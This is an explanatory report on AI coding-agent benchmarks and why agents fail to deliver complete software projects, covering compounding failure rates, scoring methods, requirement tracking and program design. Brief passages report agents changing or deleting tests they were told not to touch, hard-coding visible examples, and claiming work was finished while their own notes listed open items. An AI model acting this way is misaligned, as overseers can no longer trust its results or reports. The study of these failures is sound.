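Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 scored above 50% on 30, 25 and 24 of the 186 tasks, and each reached about 98% on at least one task. These models evidently reproduced some projects almost word for word, even though they had no internet access. Kimi K3 scored above 50% on four tasks, Claude Sonnet 5 on two, and the other eight models on none.

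Copying had little effect on the scores. Claude Opus 5 solved tasks with high containment 9.6 percentage points more often than other tasks, but there were only 25 such tasks, so leaving them out would lower its overall score by about 1.3 points. Opus 4.8 solved high-containment tasks 5.3 points more often than other tasks, and Fable 5 solved them slightly less often. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 61.2% of the projects although its containment never exceeded 15%.

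The measure detects only near-verbatim copying. A model may also remember how a library behaves or how its authors organised it, and use that knowledge to write new code. That would make the public projects easier than a new one, but the study does not estimate by how much.

### What a complete specification makes easier

E2E-SWE also leaves out some of the work in ordinary software development. Ding and colleagues describe a two-stage process in which a person and a language model turn a project's goals into a precise specification, and an agent then builds it. The benchmark tests only the second stage. An agent given the half-page description of the messaging service has to decide what happens when someone writes to a deleted account. An E2E-SWE specification would define this behavior if a test covered it, and the necessary outside libraries would already be installed.

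The agents seem to take advantage of having all the requirements at the start. The models' average runs on E2E-SWE lasted between 56 and 220 turns, but for 11 of the 13 models the longest stretch of reasoning typically came within the first 12 turns, and for six of them within the first four. Claude Fable 5 usually did its longest reasoning in the second turn, which had a median length of 63,000 tokens and on average made up about half of the run's reasoning. Ding and colleagues attribute this pattern to the task, which gives the agent the full specification and no existing code to explore. Early planning would probably help less if a user added or changed requirements along the way.

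*Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) shows how much extra information can help on issue-level tasks. The researchers took 68 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, removed the additional requirements written by the benchmark's developers, and supplied different kinds of hints. With the issue alone, the small model DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 10.3% of the tasks. With the names, locations and inputs of the functions that the tests use, it solved 29.4%. GPT-5.6 Luna improved from 55.9% to 73.5% with the same hints.

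DeepSeek's result rose to 72.1% when the researchers added descriptions of the required behaviour that another model had written from the reference solution. This figure is uncertain because they ran each task only once, and similar descriptions in a different layout gave 27.9% in another of their experiments. Such descriptions can also reveal part of the solution. E2E-SWE specifications leave the internal design to the agent but specify the behaviour to be tested. The same agents would probably complete fewer projects from the short descriptions most users write.

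### How much of the gap remains

Claude Opus 5 failed 78% of the projects in NL2Repo-Bench and 32% of those in E2E-SWE. E2E-SWE's better tests and specifications may account for much of this difference, although the two benchmarks also contain different projects. Faulty tasks could therefore cause more than half of the strongest models' failures on a benchmark like NL2Repo-Bench. They matter much less for a weak model such as Gemini 3.6 Flash, which failed 91% of the projects in NL2Repo-Bench and 88% of those in E2E-SWE.

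A substantial gap remains when the tests are carefully checked. Claude Opus 5 failed 4% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and about 30% of the E2E-SWE projects, after subtracting two percentage points for the remaining task faults. The median model in the October 2026 study failed more than half.

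## Why passing most tests does not make a working project

An agent can fail half of its projects even if nearly 98% of the behaviours it builds are correct. The median project in E2E-SWE has 38 hidden tests, and an agent with a 99% chance of passing each one, independently of the others, would pass all 38 in 68% of its attempts. Claude Opus 5, the best model in the study, solved about that share of the projects (67.7%). The median model solved 45.2%, which corresponds to a chance of just under 98% per test.

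### How small failure rates add up

Suppose the messaging service had only two behaviours, login and search, and each worked with a probability of 0.9. If a fault in one doesn't make a fault in the other more likely, both work with a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Each further behaviour multiplies the result by 0.9 again. With n independent behaviours that each work with probability p, the probability P that the whole project works is

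P = pⁿ

Solving for p gives the reliability that each behaviour needs if the project is to succeed with probability P:

p = P^(1/n)

A project with 32 behaviours needs 97.9% reliability per behaviour to succeed half the time, and 99.7% to succeed nine times out of ten.

| Chance that each behaviour works | Average number of faults among 32 behaviours | Chance that all 32 work |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6.4 | 0.1% |
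| 90% | 3.2 | 3% |
| 95% | 1.6 | 19% |
| 98% | 0.64 | 52% |
| 99% | 0.32 | 72% |
| 99.9% | 0.03 | 97% |

Raising an agent's success rate on each behaviour from 80% to 90% hardly changes how many projects it finishes. Raising it further to 98% increases the share of finished projects from about 3% to 52%.

GPT-4o solved about 90% of HumanEval's problems. If a project consisted of 32 functions of that difficulty, and they always fitted together, the model would get all of them right about 3% of the time. So the success rate would be lower for projects than for single functions even if projects posed no difficulties of their own. This calculation can't predict a real project score, though. Functions inside a larger program are harder than HumanEval problems, which lowers the success rate per function, but an agent can run its code and fix faults before it submits, which raises it.

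### ViBench 2.0

*ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026) tests agents on 17 web products modelled on widely used software. The agent builds each product from a series of feature requests, about 14 per product and 241 in all, rather than from a full specification given at the start. Grading takes place only at the end, with 544 test plans, an average of 32 per product. A build (one attempt at a product) passes only if it passes every test plan for that product.

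The three strongest of the nine models passed up to 98% of the test plans but delivered a fully working product in at most 65% of builds. No open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) delivered a fully working product. At a 98% pass rate per plan, the formula predicts that 0.98³², or 52%, of builds would pass all 32 plans.

Catasta also reports that pass@1 on the eight public products rose from 3% to 53% across three releases of one model family, while the cost per build fell by more than half. Under the formula, with 32 plans per product, raising the pass rate for each plan from about 90% to 98% would be enough to produce this increase. The actual rates may have differed, but the example shows how a steady reduction in faults can look like a sudden new ability to build whole products.

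*ViBench* tests an application by using it as a person would. For the first version, a team from the software company Replit and the investment firm Georgian wrote plain-English requirements based on anonymised applications that Replit's customers had built, then wrote test plans for the finished product. Vaezipoor's *Vibe Check* gives examples such as clicking through a booking, listing an item for sale or playing a round of the party game Mafia. An AI agent carries out each plan in a browser, entering one command at a time and looking at the result before choosing the next. The agent can therefore test any design, without the prescribed identifiers that the E2EDev tests rely on.

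In *ViBench*, the grading agent agreed with human experts on 99% of 1,082 test steps. That is a good result for a partial score, but the grader's errors compound under a strict score, just as the coding agent's do. The applications in Vibe Code Bench, which Tran and colleagues also grade through a browser, have about 100 steps each. If one failed step were enough to fail an application, a grader that wrongly failed 0.5% of correct steps would reject 39% of flawless applications of that size. Catasta reports validating the ViBench 2.0 grading protocol to keep the strict score reliable.

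Catasta is president and head of AI at Replit, according to Anthropic's *Evaluating and improving Replit Agent at scale* (2026), and Replit sells an agent that builds web products from users' requests. Georgian has invested in Replit. Replit gains if people believe that such agents are improving fast, as Catasta's paper concludes, but it also has a reason to want accurate scores because it uses ViBench 2.0 to choose models for its own platform. According to *Partial Routing* (2026), Replit used the earlier version alongside online trials of its agent. Outsiders can repeat the tests on the eight public products, but not on the nine that Replit holds back.

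The March results on Vibe Code Bench, a different company's benchmark, showed a similar gap between partial and complete scores. Progress has also been rapid on the first ViBench, where the best score had risen from 46% to 87.8% by May 2026, according to Vaezipoor, although the later figure covers a larger set of 24 applications.

### Failures that occur together

The formula assumes that failures are independent, but in real software they often aren't. Imagine 100 builds with 32 test plans each. If 98% of the 3,200 plans pass, 64 fail. If each failure is in a different build, only 36 builds are complete. If two builds fail all their plans and the others fail none, 98 are complete. If failures are independent, about 52 are complete.

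The completion rate depends on how many failures the average faulty build contains. If m is the average number of failed plans among builds with at least one failure, then

P = 1 − n(1 − p) / m

This holds whether or not the failures are independent, as long as every product has n plans. With 32 plans and a 98% pass rate, if failures are independent, 52% of builds are complete and m is about 1.3. For 65% to be complete, m has to be about 1.8, and a slight tendency for failures to occur together is enough to raise it that far.

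Such clusters can occur when many features depend on the same piece of code. If login fails in the messaging service, every plan that begins by logging in fails too. An early mistake can also damage features that the agent adds later. This may help explain why the best model solved only 18.5% of the tasks in Lin (2026), *Multi-step SWE*, where each task is a chain of 5 to 15 dependent steps.

Differences in difficulty between products have a similar effect. Suppose half of the products have a pass rate of 99.5% per plan and the other half 96.5%. The average is still 98%, but the expected share of complete builds rises from 52% to 59%, because failures are concentrated in the harder products. Differences within a product lower that share. If 30 of a product's plans always pass and the two difficult ones pass 68% of the time, the average is again 98%, but only 46% of the builds are complete.

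The ViBench 2.0 figures are weak evidence for clustering. The 98% and the 65% are each the highest value among three models and may come from different models. A pass rate that rounds to 98% could also be anywhere from 97.5% to 98.5%, and over that range the formula predicts that between 44% and 62% of products will be complete.

E2EDev gives a better comparison because it reports both tests passed and requirements met for the same applications. The applications that GPT-4o wrote from a single prompt passed 60.9% of the tests, and each requirement has 2.9 tests on average. If the tests failed independently, the applications would meet about 24% of the requirements, but they met 46.0%. Tests of the same requirement evidently tend to pass or fail together, as one would expect when they run the same code.

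Sometimes everything in an application fails at once. In *ViBench*, some open-weight models had complete failure rates of up to 40%. A partial score averaged over many projects is therefore a poor guide to the state of any one of them. An average of 60% might come from projects that each have many small faults, or from a mixture of good projects and ones that never start.

### Partial and complete scores

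The main complaint against full resolution is that it treats all failures alike. *CodeTeam* (2026) describes a system that divides a project among several agents. In 520 attempts at the libraries in NL2Repo-Bench, it passed an average of 48.24% of the tests, compared with 43.25% for an older system, CodeS. Its best attempt passed 96.88%. Since no attempt passed every test, its full resolution is zero, the same as for a system that writes no code.

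The latest models do much better on some strict tests, but their failures still vary. In *Zero2Repo* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved 15 of 17 from-scratch projects, while the weakest of the 18 combinations of model and harness solved one. Most of the failed projects that were fully graded were near misses, but another 51 unsuccessful runs never reached full grading. Scoring both kinds of failure as zero hides a difference that someone trying to improve an agent needs to see.

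A strict score is also more vulnerable to faulty tests like those OpenAI found in SWE-Bench Pro. If one test in 40 is unfair, a correct program loses 2.5 points of its partial score but all of its full-resolution score.

Partial scores are useful for training and diagnosis. A model that learns by trial and error gets little guidance if nearly every attempt scores zero. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, a revised set of 50 tasks in the style of ProgramBench, gives credit for each behaviour that the new program reproduces. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) also records an agent's progress every 30 minutes during runs of up to three hours, which can show whether the agent is still advancing or has stalled.

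If an agent builds a messaging service that passes 38 of 40 tests and the two failures concern account deletion, the service may leave messages in strangers' inboxes that the law or the user required it to erase. A programmer might fix this in ten minutes, but a user who can't read code may never notice the fault, and so never ask an agent to fix it. For such users, full resolution is the better measure of whether the agent has finished the job.

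High partial scores can also come from work the agent didn't do. In *Take It From Here*, Chen (2026) asked agents to take over existing projects and make a requested change. Even when the agents received a correct statement of what the software should do after the change, only 9.01% of attempts passed the tests for the new behaviour. Yet 96.40% of the projects built and 90.99% passed the regression tests. The three rates average about 65%, but the share of complete deliveries was 8.11%. Nearly all of the shortfall comes from failures to make the change itself, rather than from many small risks multiplied together.

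The same problem arises when a benchmark combines tests for existing and new behaviour into one score. In *WideSWE* (2026), which covers changes that involve several codebases, a Gemini model passed 97.18% of the tests for existing behaviour and 8.67% of those for new behaviour. In another experiment in the study, tests for existing behaviour outnumber those for new behaviour by about seven to one. At that ratio, the model's combined score would be about 86%, although it had implemented very little of what the tasks required.

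Even the number of tests in the calculation can be misleading. Testing software collects tests from their files before running them, and it may miss some, for instance because a file refers to a module the agent never wrote. In *CodeTeam*, 85 attempts passed every test the software collected, but on average they passed only 64.16% of the complete set. Duplicate tests, one of the problems Vetto tries to remove, also distort partial scores. If ten tests check the same behaviour, a fault there lowers the score ten times as much as a fault in behaviour that only one test checks. Exact duplicates don't affect full resolution, because a single failure already rules it out.

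Reporting both numbers avoids some of these problems. *When Coding Agents Outpace Review* (Lv, 2026) used 43 tasks from company codebases, with 750 points that experts had checked. Most of the 11 combinations of model and harness scored between 52.1 and 78.1, but the highest rate of complete deliveries was 14.0%. The agents seem to have done much of the work but seldom finished it. Vetto reports the share of tasks each model resolved, the share it almost resolved and its average partial score.

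*NL2Repo-Pro* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) criticizes both measures, because a single pass-or-fail result for the whole task misses partial work and the share of tests passed can overstate it. Its 150 tasks are based on libraries with a median of 74,000 lines, and each task has a separate specification for every feature. A feature, much like a requirement in E2EDev, is a natural unit for scoring between a single test and a whole project.

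Another option is to decide in advance which faults are unacceptable. In Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of changes to existing codebases, a solution earns weighted credit for each criterion it meets, but scores zero if it fails one marked as blocking. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score, 45.5%. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, had experienced maintainers of open-source projects write the criteria for the first version. Their judgement affects the score, since someone has to choose the blocking criteria. For the messaging service, deleting a former user's messages would surely be a blocking fault, while showing search results in an odd order might lose the solution only a few points.

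## Keeping track of requirements

If an agent builds a messaging service that leaves a deleted user's messages in other people's inboxes, the service fails the same hidden test whatever the cause. The agent may never have learned that the messages had to be removed, may have known at the start and later forgotten, or may have remembered but overlooked the search index.

Suppose the service is already running without account deletion, and the company asks an agent to add it. The written request covers only deleting accounts. The rule that users' messages must be deleted too has to pass through six steps, and the agent can lose it at any of them.

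| Step | How the agent can lose the rule |
|---|---|
| Finding it | The agent never asks the colleague responsible for privacy, who knows that sent messages must disappear from recipients' inboxes |
| Retaining it | The agent hears the rule in the first hour, spends three hours on the login code, and then works from a plan that leaves the rule out |
| Locating every file it affects | The agent changes the account and message files but overlooks the search index, which keeps its own copy of the text |
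| Implementing it | The agent deletes messages by the sender's current name and misses those sent under an earlier one |
| Testing it | The agent tries out deletion with a new account that has never sent a message |
| Reporting it | The agent writes that account deletion is finished, although its own notes still list the search index as open |

If the agent fails to find, remember or correctly implement the rule, the program will be wrong. The agent may catch the mistake by testing, and with an accurate report, the company would at least know what is missing.

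### An assignment with 26 colleagues

E2E-SWE's specifications cover every tested behaviour, so an agent doesn't have to ask anyone what to build. *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) tests agents on the whole sequence. In each of its 101 assignments, released in November, the agent joins a simulated software company with 26 colleagues and extends a real codebase. The codebases cover 11 programming languages and 12 application areas.

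In *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (Cornelißen, 2026), the agent gets a briefing of a little over 200 words and access to a project board, documents, chat histories and earlier code changes. On average, six of the colleagues hold requirements that the agent needs. The agent has eight hours to find these requirements, write and test the code, and leave a handover note. The reference solutions add an average of almost 3,000 lines in 60 files. That is more code than the average complete project in PolyCodeEval, so these assignments are close to project-level tasks in size, even though the agent starts from existing code.

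Antipov (2026) explains in *На экзаменах гении, в офисе беспомощны. ИИ-программисты провалили более 90% рабочих задач* that some of the company's documents describe ideas it has since rejected, and others contradict the developers' chats. A colleague may know only part of the answer, refer the agent to someone else, or ask it to wait. An assignment counts as complete only if the agent meets every requirement and breaks nothing that worked before.

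Claude Opus 5.5 passed 63.8% of the tests for new behaviour and completed seven of the 101 assignments. GPT-6 Astra passed 62.9% and completed eight. The next best of the 11 models, Seed Evolving, passed 39.1% and completed one, and none of the others completed more than one.

Newer models may do better. *ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) tested 18 models on 56 simulated office days, each with 15 colleagues. The tasks are general office work rather than programming, but they also involve inferring obligations and coordinating with other people. Claude Fable 5.2 completed every responsibility on 69.6% of the days, while 13 of the models did so on fewer than 20%.

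### Finding and retaining a requirement

The figures for individual steps in SWE-CoWork come only from runs of Claude Opus 5.5. Another language model, GPT-6 Astra, classified Opus's actions, and the researchers call the links between those actions and Opus's results exploratory, according to Cornelißen. Other agents may lose requirements at different steps. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, hardly ever wrote to a colleague and learned only about 2% of the requirements that colleagues held.

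On average, Opus sent 93% of its first questions about an item on the project board to the colleague responsible for that item, yet it obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. One reason is that it lost track of its own questions. In 450 cases a colleague put off answering, and in 153 of them (34%) Opus never asked again, although Antipov notes that it still had hours left. If the privacy colleague in the messaging company had replied that she would look into a question about account deletion after lunch, Opus would quite often have built the feature without her answer.

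A language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, simulates these colleagues. A real colleague might come back after lunch without a reminder, or mention the rule about messages before anyone asked. She might also misunderstand the question or never reply. The study did not compare the simulated colleagues with real ones, so Opus might obtain more or less than 64% of the requirements in a real company.

Agents can complete many more tasks when they are able to ask about missing requirements. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 tasks based on software jobs from the freelance platform Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. The agent receives an incomplete request and can ask a simulated client any number of questions. A second model checks each of the client's answers before the agent sees it. After its last question, the agent builds the software without further contact. GPT-5.6 Luna passed all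 the acceptance tests on 6% of the tasks when it could not ask questions and on 49% when it could. The best of the nine models, GPT-6 Astra, reached 67%.

In real projects, however, asking questions only at the start can miss some requirements. In the original conversations between clients and freelancers, an average of 69% of the requirements missing from the first request came up in the first quarter of the recorded period. The rest emerged later, when a freelancer might already have written much of the code.

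An agent can also misunderstand the client's answers. To measure this, Li and colleagues copied each agent at the end of the questioning and asked the copy questions about what the client wanted. The models got between 2.8% and 6.4% of the requirements that the client had fully disclosed plainly wrong. Agents seem to misunderstand requirements much less often than they fail to obtain them, at least when a second model has checked the client's replies.

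Retaining requirements is a separate problem, which is easier to see when the agent has them all in writing. *Benchmarking and Studying the LLM-based Agent System in End-to-End Software Development* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, November 2025) introduces E2EDevBench, which is unrelated to the E2EDev web applications. It consists of 50 Python projects, whose original versions average 19 files and about 2,000 lines. For each project, the agent receives a requirements document, with nearly 60 entries on average, and writes the project itself.

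The best setup used Gemini 2.5 Pro, with one agent writing the code and a second testing it, and met 53.5% of the requirements. A single agent doing both jobs with the same model met 43.0%. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the single agent, which switched between coding and testing, focused on local repairs and lost track of the remaining requirements.

Adding a third agent to write a design document before development lowered the result to 32.8%. The developer agent still had the original requirements, but it apparently followed the design over them and copied its mistakes. In the messaging service, if the design mentioned a "delete account" button but not the messages, the developer agent might leave out the rule about them.

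Chance also affects which requirements an agent meets. Zeng and colleagues ran the two-agent version three times with Gemini 2.5 Pro. It met 796 requirements in all three runs, but it met another 526 in only one of them. The model could evidently implement those 526, since it did so once.

The 53.5% is a cautious estimate. A language model judged each requirement three times, and Zeng and colleagues counted the requirement as met only if all three verdicts were positive. Going by their averages, about 31 requirements per project got three positive verdicts, 16 got three negative ones, and around 11 got mixed verdicts. If the agents had met all the mixed ones, the share would be about 72%. In a check on ten projects, the model agreed with each of three human experts on 76% to 84% of the requirements, nearly as often as the experts agreed with one another.

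### Locating every affected file

Neither SWE-CoWork nor E2EDevBench gives a separate figure for requirements that an agent remembers but applies in too few places. This could easily happen in SWE-CoWork, where a programmer's solution to one assignment adds code to 60 files on average. The problem may be worse when a change spans several codebases. Sun (2026) found in *CrossSWE* that inconsistencies between codebases were the most common type of failure in such work, at 44.2%.

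Account deletion is a difficult rule because the relevant files don't delete anything yet, so the agent cannot find them by searching for "delete". It has to look for all the code that stores or copies a message, perhaps including a feature that exports a user's data. The colleague who knows the privacy rule may not know that the export feature exists, so the agent would still have to do this search even if she explained the rule perfectly.

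### Known requirements that still fail

In the Opus runs, 56% of the failed tests that could be matched to a particular requirement involved a requirement the agent already knew. Missing information can therefore explain at most 44% of these failures. In 49 runs, Opus stopped before finishing the assignment.

Agents did not always follow the rules they were given, even when doing so required no new code. The instructions for 94 of the assignments explicitly prohibited changes to existing tests, but in 15 of those, according to Cornelißen, agents changed or deleted test code.

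E2EDevBench describes in more detail what was wrong with the code. Zeng and colleagues sorted requirements that the agents had failed to meet by the type of error involved. The examples from the messaging service are added for illustration.

| Type of error | Share of unmet requirements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Feature entirely missing | 32.4% | Users have no way to delete an account |
| Empty placeholder | 6.4% | The delete function exists but does nothing |
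| Incomplete behaviour | 11.7% | The service deletes the account but keeps the messages |
| Faulty core logic | 17.7% | The service deletes the messages a user received, not the ones they sent |
| Wrong output or data format | 6.0% | The confirmation lacks a field that the specification prescribes |
| Wrong interface | 10.4% | The delete function expects an account number instead of a name |
| Failure of something it depends on | 15.3% | Deletion is correct, but nobody can log in to use it |

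Zeng and colleagues' conclusion that agents fail mainly because they omit requirements, and less because they write incorrect code, holds only if placeholders and incomplete features count as omissions, which brings the total to 50.5%. Entirely missing features (32.4%) were about as common as features built in full but incorrectly (34.1%), so an agent that left nothing out would still have failed many requirements.

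In roughly one case in seven (the last category in the table), the immediate cause was another part of the program. All these figures are for Gemini 2.5 models from 2025, and newer models may well make a different mix of errors.

SWE-Clar has newer evidence on the difference between understanding a requirement and implementing it. When a model could correctly explain a requirement, its code passed the tests for that requirement 86% to 91% of the time, depending on the model. When its explanation was wrong, its code passed them 34% to 68% of the time. Understanding clearly helps, but the models' code still failed the tests for around one in ten of the requirements they explained correctly.

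### Building for the visible examples

An agent may also test its work and be misled by the result. If the company supplies an example in which a user with two messages deletes her account, the agent can write code that handles this example but fails for a user with two thousand messages, or one whose messages are in the search index. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, October 2026) studied this problem with 25 tasks in which a coding agent has to build or improve another agent, such as a program that uses a language model to translate scientific PDFs or control a computer's desktop.

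Ten of the tasks start from an empty workspace, and ten add capabilities to an existing agent. For each of these 20 tasks, the coding agent receives written requirements and two example cases on which it can test its work and get feedback. The final score depends on six hidden cases. Some of these cover requirements that appear in the written text but not in the examples, so an agent that reads the text carefully has a fair chance to prepare for them.

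In 11 of the 50 attempts to build an agent from scratch, the product scored at least 90 out of 100 on the visible cases, but those 11 products averaged 9.9 on the hidden cases. One coding agent had written the two examples directly into its program. In the other five commissions, which involve raising an existing agent's score on a benchmark, improvements averaged 13.1 points on the visible cases and 1.8 on the hidden ones, even though both sets of cases came from the same collection of tasks.

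The low scores have other causes besides narrow construction. Wang and colleagues examined 270 runs of the newly built agents on hidden cases and found that 58% failed a basic validity check, mostly because the program crashed or ran out of time. The agents also contain a language model whose output can vary between runs, which makes them harder to build reliably than a messaging service. The five models that built the agents included GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro but none of the latest models. The best average score on the ten new agents was only 19.1.

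Giving the coding agent some examples still works better than giving it none. In a smaller experiment on two tasks, with three attempts in each condition, Wang and colleagues varied the number of examples the agent could see. The PDF translator scored 0 with no examples, 34.3 with two and 33.2 with four. An agent that turns documents into presentations scored 4.2, 33.5 and 15.2. The first examples probably help the coding agent get the basic program running, but additional ones did not get it to address the remaining requirements.

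Explicitly telling the coding agents to write more test cases and run the finished agent from start to finish did not clearly help either. The average rose from 39.2 to 48.9 on the translator, which is within normal variation, and hardly changed on the presentations. An agent's own tests can miss the same things the agent missed when writing the code. In E2EDevBench, the agents' code passed 93% of the tests the agents had written but only 60% of tests adapted from the original projects.

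In eight of the ten commissions in which DeepSeek V4 Pro extended an existing agent, the final code violated a requirement on the hidden cases even after it had been flagged for violating the same requirement on the visible cases. The coding agent may have fixed the fault only for the example in the feedback, or not at all.

Other requirements appear to be met in the code but are not met when the program runs. In 28 of the 33 attempts in which coding agents delivered an extension to an existing agent, some of the new capabilities were missing, unused or only partly implemented. A capability is unused if the code for it exists but the program never runs it. For example, the messaging service might contain a working function for removing words from the search index that nothing calls. Someone reading the code could easily conclude that the agent had met the requirement. A language model also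 reviewed the source code of the newly built agents. Excluding those built by the weakest model, agents that scored zero on the hidden cases got almost the same marks as the others (44.2 and 45.8).

### What the agent reports as done

Claude Opus 5.5 listed 826 requirements as done in its SWE-CoWork handover notes, about eight per assignment, but 255 of them (31%) failed their tests. If each requirement had an independent 31% chance of failing, all eight would work in only about 5% of assignments.

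The figure does not show whether Opus had any sign that those requirements were failing. It may have run inadequate tests and relied on the results. In at least one case, it did have the information. Antipov describes a run in which Opus declared the job finished while its own notes still listed eight open items.

Wang and colleagues checked 61 final reports for claims of completion that contradicted the coding agent's own records, and found nine (15%). This test is narrower than the one in SWE-CoWork, because a report passes if the agent had no evidence against it, even if the product then fails on the hidden cases. None of the reports in which the agent admitted partial failure conflicted with the records. A message that the search index is unfinished is therefore probably more trustworthy than a message that everything works, although 61 reports are too few to be sure.

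The programs that agents built sometimes also reported work as complete when it didn't meet the requirements. One coding agent extended a program that writes documentation about changes to a codebase. On every hidden case, the extended program left four of the five required types of output empty but still reported the run as complete.

### Complete requirements without more complete assignments

Xuan describes a control experiment in which GPT-6 Astra and Seed Evolving received every requirement at the start. Both passed about 16 percentage points more of the tests for new behaviour, with GPT-6 Astra rising from 62.9% to almost 79%, but neither completed more assignments. This suggests that missing information is not the main obstacle to completing them.

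The 16 points amount to about 43% of the tests that GPT-6 Astra originally failed. In the Opus runs, missing information could explain at most 44% of failures. The two figures come from different models and methods, so the close match is partly luck. Still, both suggest that most of the failed tests covered requirements the agents had.

The additional passing tests did not complete any assignments because the unfinished ones were far from complete. If every assignment is weighted equally, the 93 that GPT-6 Astra left unfinished passed an average of about 60% of their new tests in the original experiment and 77% with the full requirements.

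The experiment could also have missed a modest benefit because so few assignments were completed. A score of eight out of 101 would typically vary by two or three assignments by chance.

SWE-Clar had a very different result. GPT-5.6 Luna solved 49% of the tasks when it had to question the client and 75% when it had complete requirements from the start. GLM-5.3 Flash improved from 39% to 71%. Each task has only about five requirements. If requirements failed independently, Luna's scores would correspond to about 87% reliability per requirement when it asked questions and 94% when it had the full list. At that level, a model that is slightly more reliable on each requirement completes many more tasks.

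The agents in SWE-CoWork were less reliable and had more to build. An agent that gets each requirement right 79% of the time would get five independent requirements all right in 31% of its attempts, but 15 in only 3%.

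## Planning the code and dividing the work

Once the requirements for the messaging service are clear, an agent has to decide how to build it. It has to make some of these decisions before writing most of the code, because that code depends on them.

### Decisions that come before the code

The agent has to divide the program into modules that each do one job, such as handling accounts, messages or search. It also has to define the interfaces between them, which are the functions each module offers the others, including their names, inputs and results. It has to choose data structures, such as the format of a stored message. Finally, it has to plan to build each module after the ones it uses, starting with accounts, then messages, then search.

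Sometimes two parts of the code depend on each other, so it isn't obvious which to write first. The message code needs accounts because every message has a sender, but account deletion needs the message code because the user's messages must be deleted too. The agent can solve this by defining an interface first. If it decides that the message module will have a function called `delete_messages(user_id)`, it can write the account code and fill in that function later.

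A wrong line is usually easy to correct, but a wrong design choice can require changes in many places. If the search omits messages sent on the last day of a date range, the agent changes one comparison. Suppose the agent records senders by name and later finds that users must be able to change their names. The inbox, the search, the deletion code and every stored message depend on that choice. If ten places need changing and the agent has a 98% chance of getting each one right, it has about an 82% chance of getting all ten right. The mistake can also stay hidden for a long time, since everything works until somebody changes a name.

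### Rebuilding 200 programs

Yang and colleagues designed ProgramBench to leave all of these decisions to the agent, which has to rebuild a program from its documentation and an executable that it can run but not read. The 200 tasks come from open-source programs, mostly written in Rust, Go, C or C++. They range from small command-line tools to the SQLite database, the FFmpeg video converter and the interpreter for the PHP programming language. The median original program has 8,635 lines of code in 50 files, and the largest has 2.7 million lines.

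The executable takes the place of a detailed specification. If the documentation mentions an option but doesn't explain what happens when the input file is empty, the agent can find out by running the original program on an empty file, but only if it thinks to test that case.

An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 created the hidden tests by trying many inputs on each original program and recording what happened. The tests compare printed output, created files and similar results. Yang and colleagues audited all 200 tasks and found no test that used an option missing from the documentation. The agent being tested can also run the original program to see what any command should produce, so unfair tests probably explain little of the result.

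The May 2026 paper reports results for nine models, all run in the same simple harness with up to six hours per program and no internet access. No model fully resolved any task. Claude Opus 4.7 came closest, passing at least 95% of the tests on 3.0% of the tasks, or six programs. Claude Opus 4.6 did so on 2.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 1.6%. The other six models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did not reach 95% on any task. Models generally did better on small tools than on programs like FFmpeg.

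In 98.1% of the 1,800 runs, the agent chose to stop and submit its program rather than running out of time. The number of tests does make it very hard to fully resolve a task. Even with an independent 99.9% chance of passing each test, an agent would pass all 770 tests of a median task in only 46% of its attempts.

### How the models designed their programs

Yang and colleagues compared designs in the 207 runs where the new program passed at least 75% of the tests. The models' versions had a median of 1,173 lines in 3 files, compared with 3,068 lines in 15 files for the originals. The models also wrote far fewer functions than the original programmers, and made them longer. The table gives figures for four of the models. Its last column covers all runs, including those that passed fewer tests.

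| Model | Number of functions, relative to the original | Average function length, relative to the original | Share of the final code from the largest single edit (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 29% | 116% | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 24% | 146% | 44% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16% | 162% | 53% |
| GPT-5.4 | 10% | 108% | at least 96% |

GPT-5.4 typically wrote nearly the whole program in one step. In 39.5% of its runs, it never modified an existing file, so it kept its first design.

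None of this proves that large files cause failures. A program that lacks some of the original's features needs less code anyway, and putting everything in one file means the agent has fewer interfaces to design. Large files are more likely to cause problems later, when someone has to change one part of a long function without affecting the rest.

There is better evidence that the models chose their programming languages poorly. They picked Python in 36% of the runs, although most of the original programs are written in much faster languages. In a separate experiment, Yang and colleagues barred the models from using the original program's language. The two Claude Opus models did worse, but the scores of all three GPT models rose by about 4%. Removing an option would not have helped the GPT models if they had already been choosing the languages they worked best in.

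The first complete solution came within a week of the paper. On 12 May, Lieret (2026), one of the researchers behind the benchmark, reported in *The first ProgramBench task was just solved by GPT 5.5 high/xhigh* that GPT-5.5 had solved the same task at two reasoning levels, choosing C for one and Python for the other. According to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026), GPT-5.5 had by then almost resolved 13.5% of the tasks, or 27 programs, compared with six for Claude Opus 4.7. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives what appears to be a ProgramBench score of 7.0% for that model, third among 66, which would be 14 complete programs. Agents have also done better on MirrorCode, a benchmark from Epoch AI with a similar task.

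Poor design is unlikely to be the main reason for the low ProgramBench scores. The slightly older Claude Fable 5 solved about two-thirds of the E2E-SWE projects, which are similar in size and also leave the design to the agent. The bigger differences between the benchmarks are that E2E-SWE gives the agent a written description of every tested behaviour and has far fewer tests to pass.

### Planning with a graph

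Some researchers have tried to improve the design by making the agent plan in a stricter form. *RPG* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that plans in ordinary language are too vague about how parts depend on each other and drift as an agent revises them. It proposes a Repository Planning Graph, in which each node represents a feature and the place where its code will go: a folder for a large feature, a file for a smaller one, and a function or class for the smallest. Links between nodes record which data pass from one part to another and which files have to come first.

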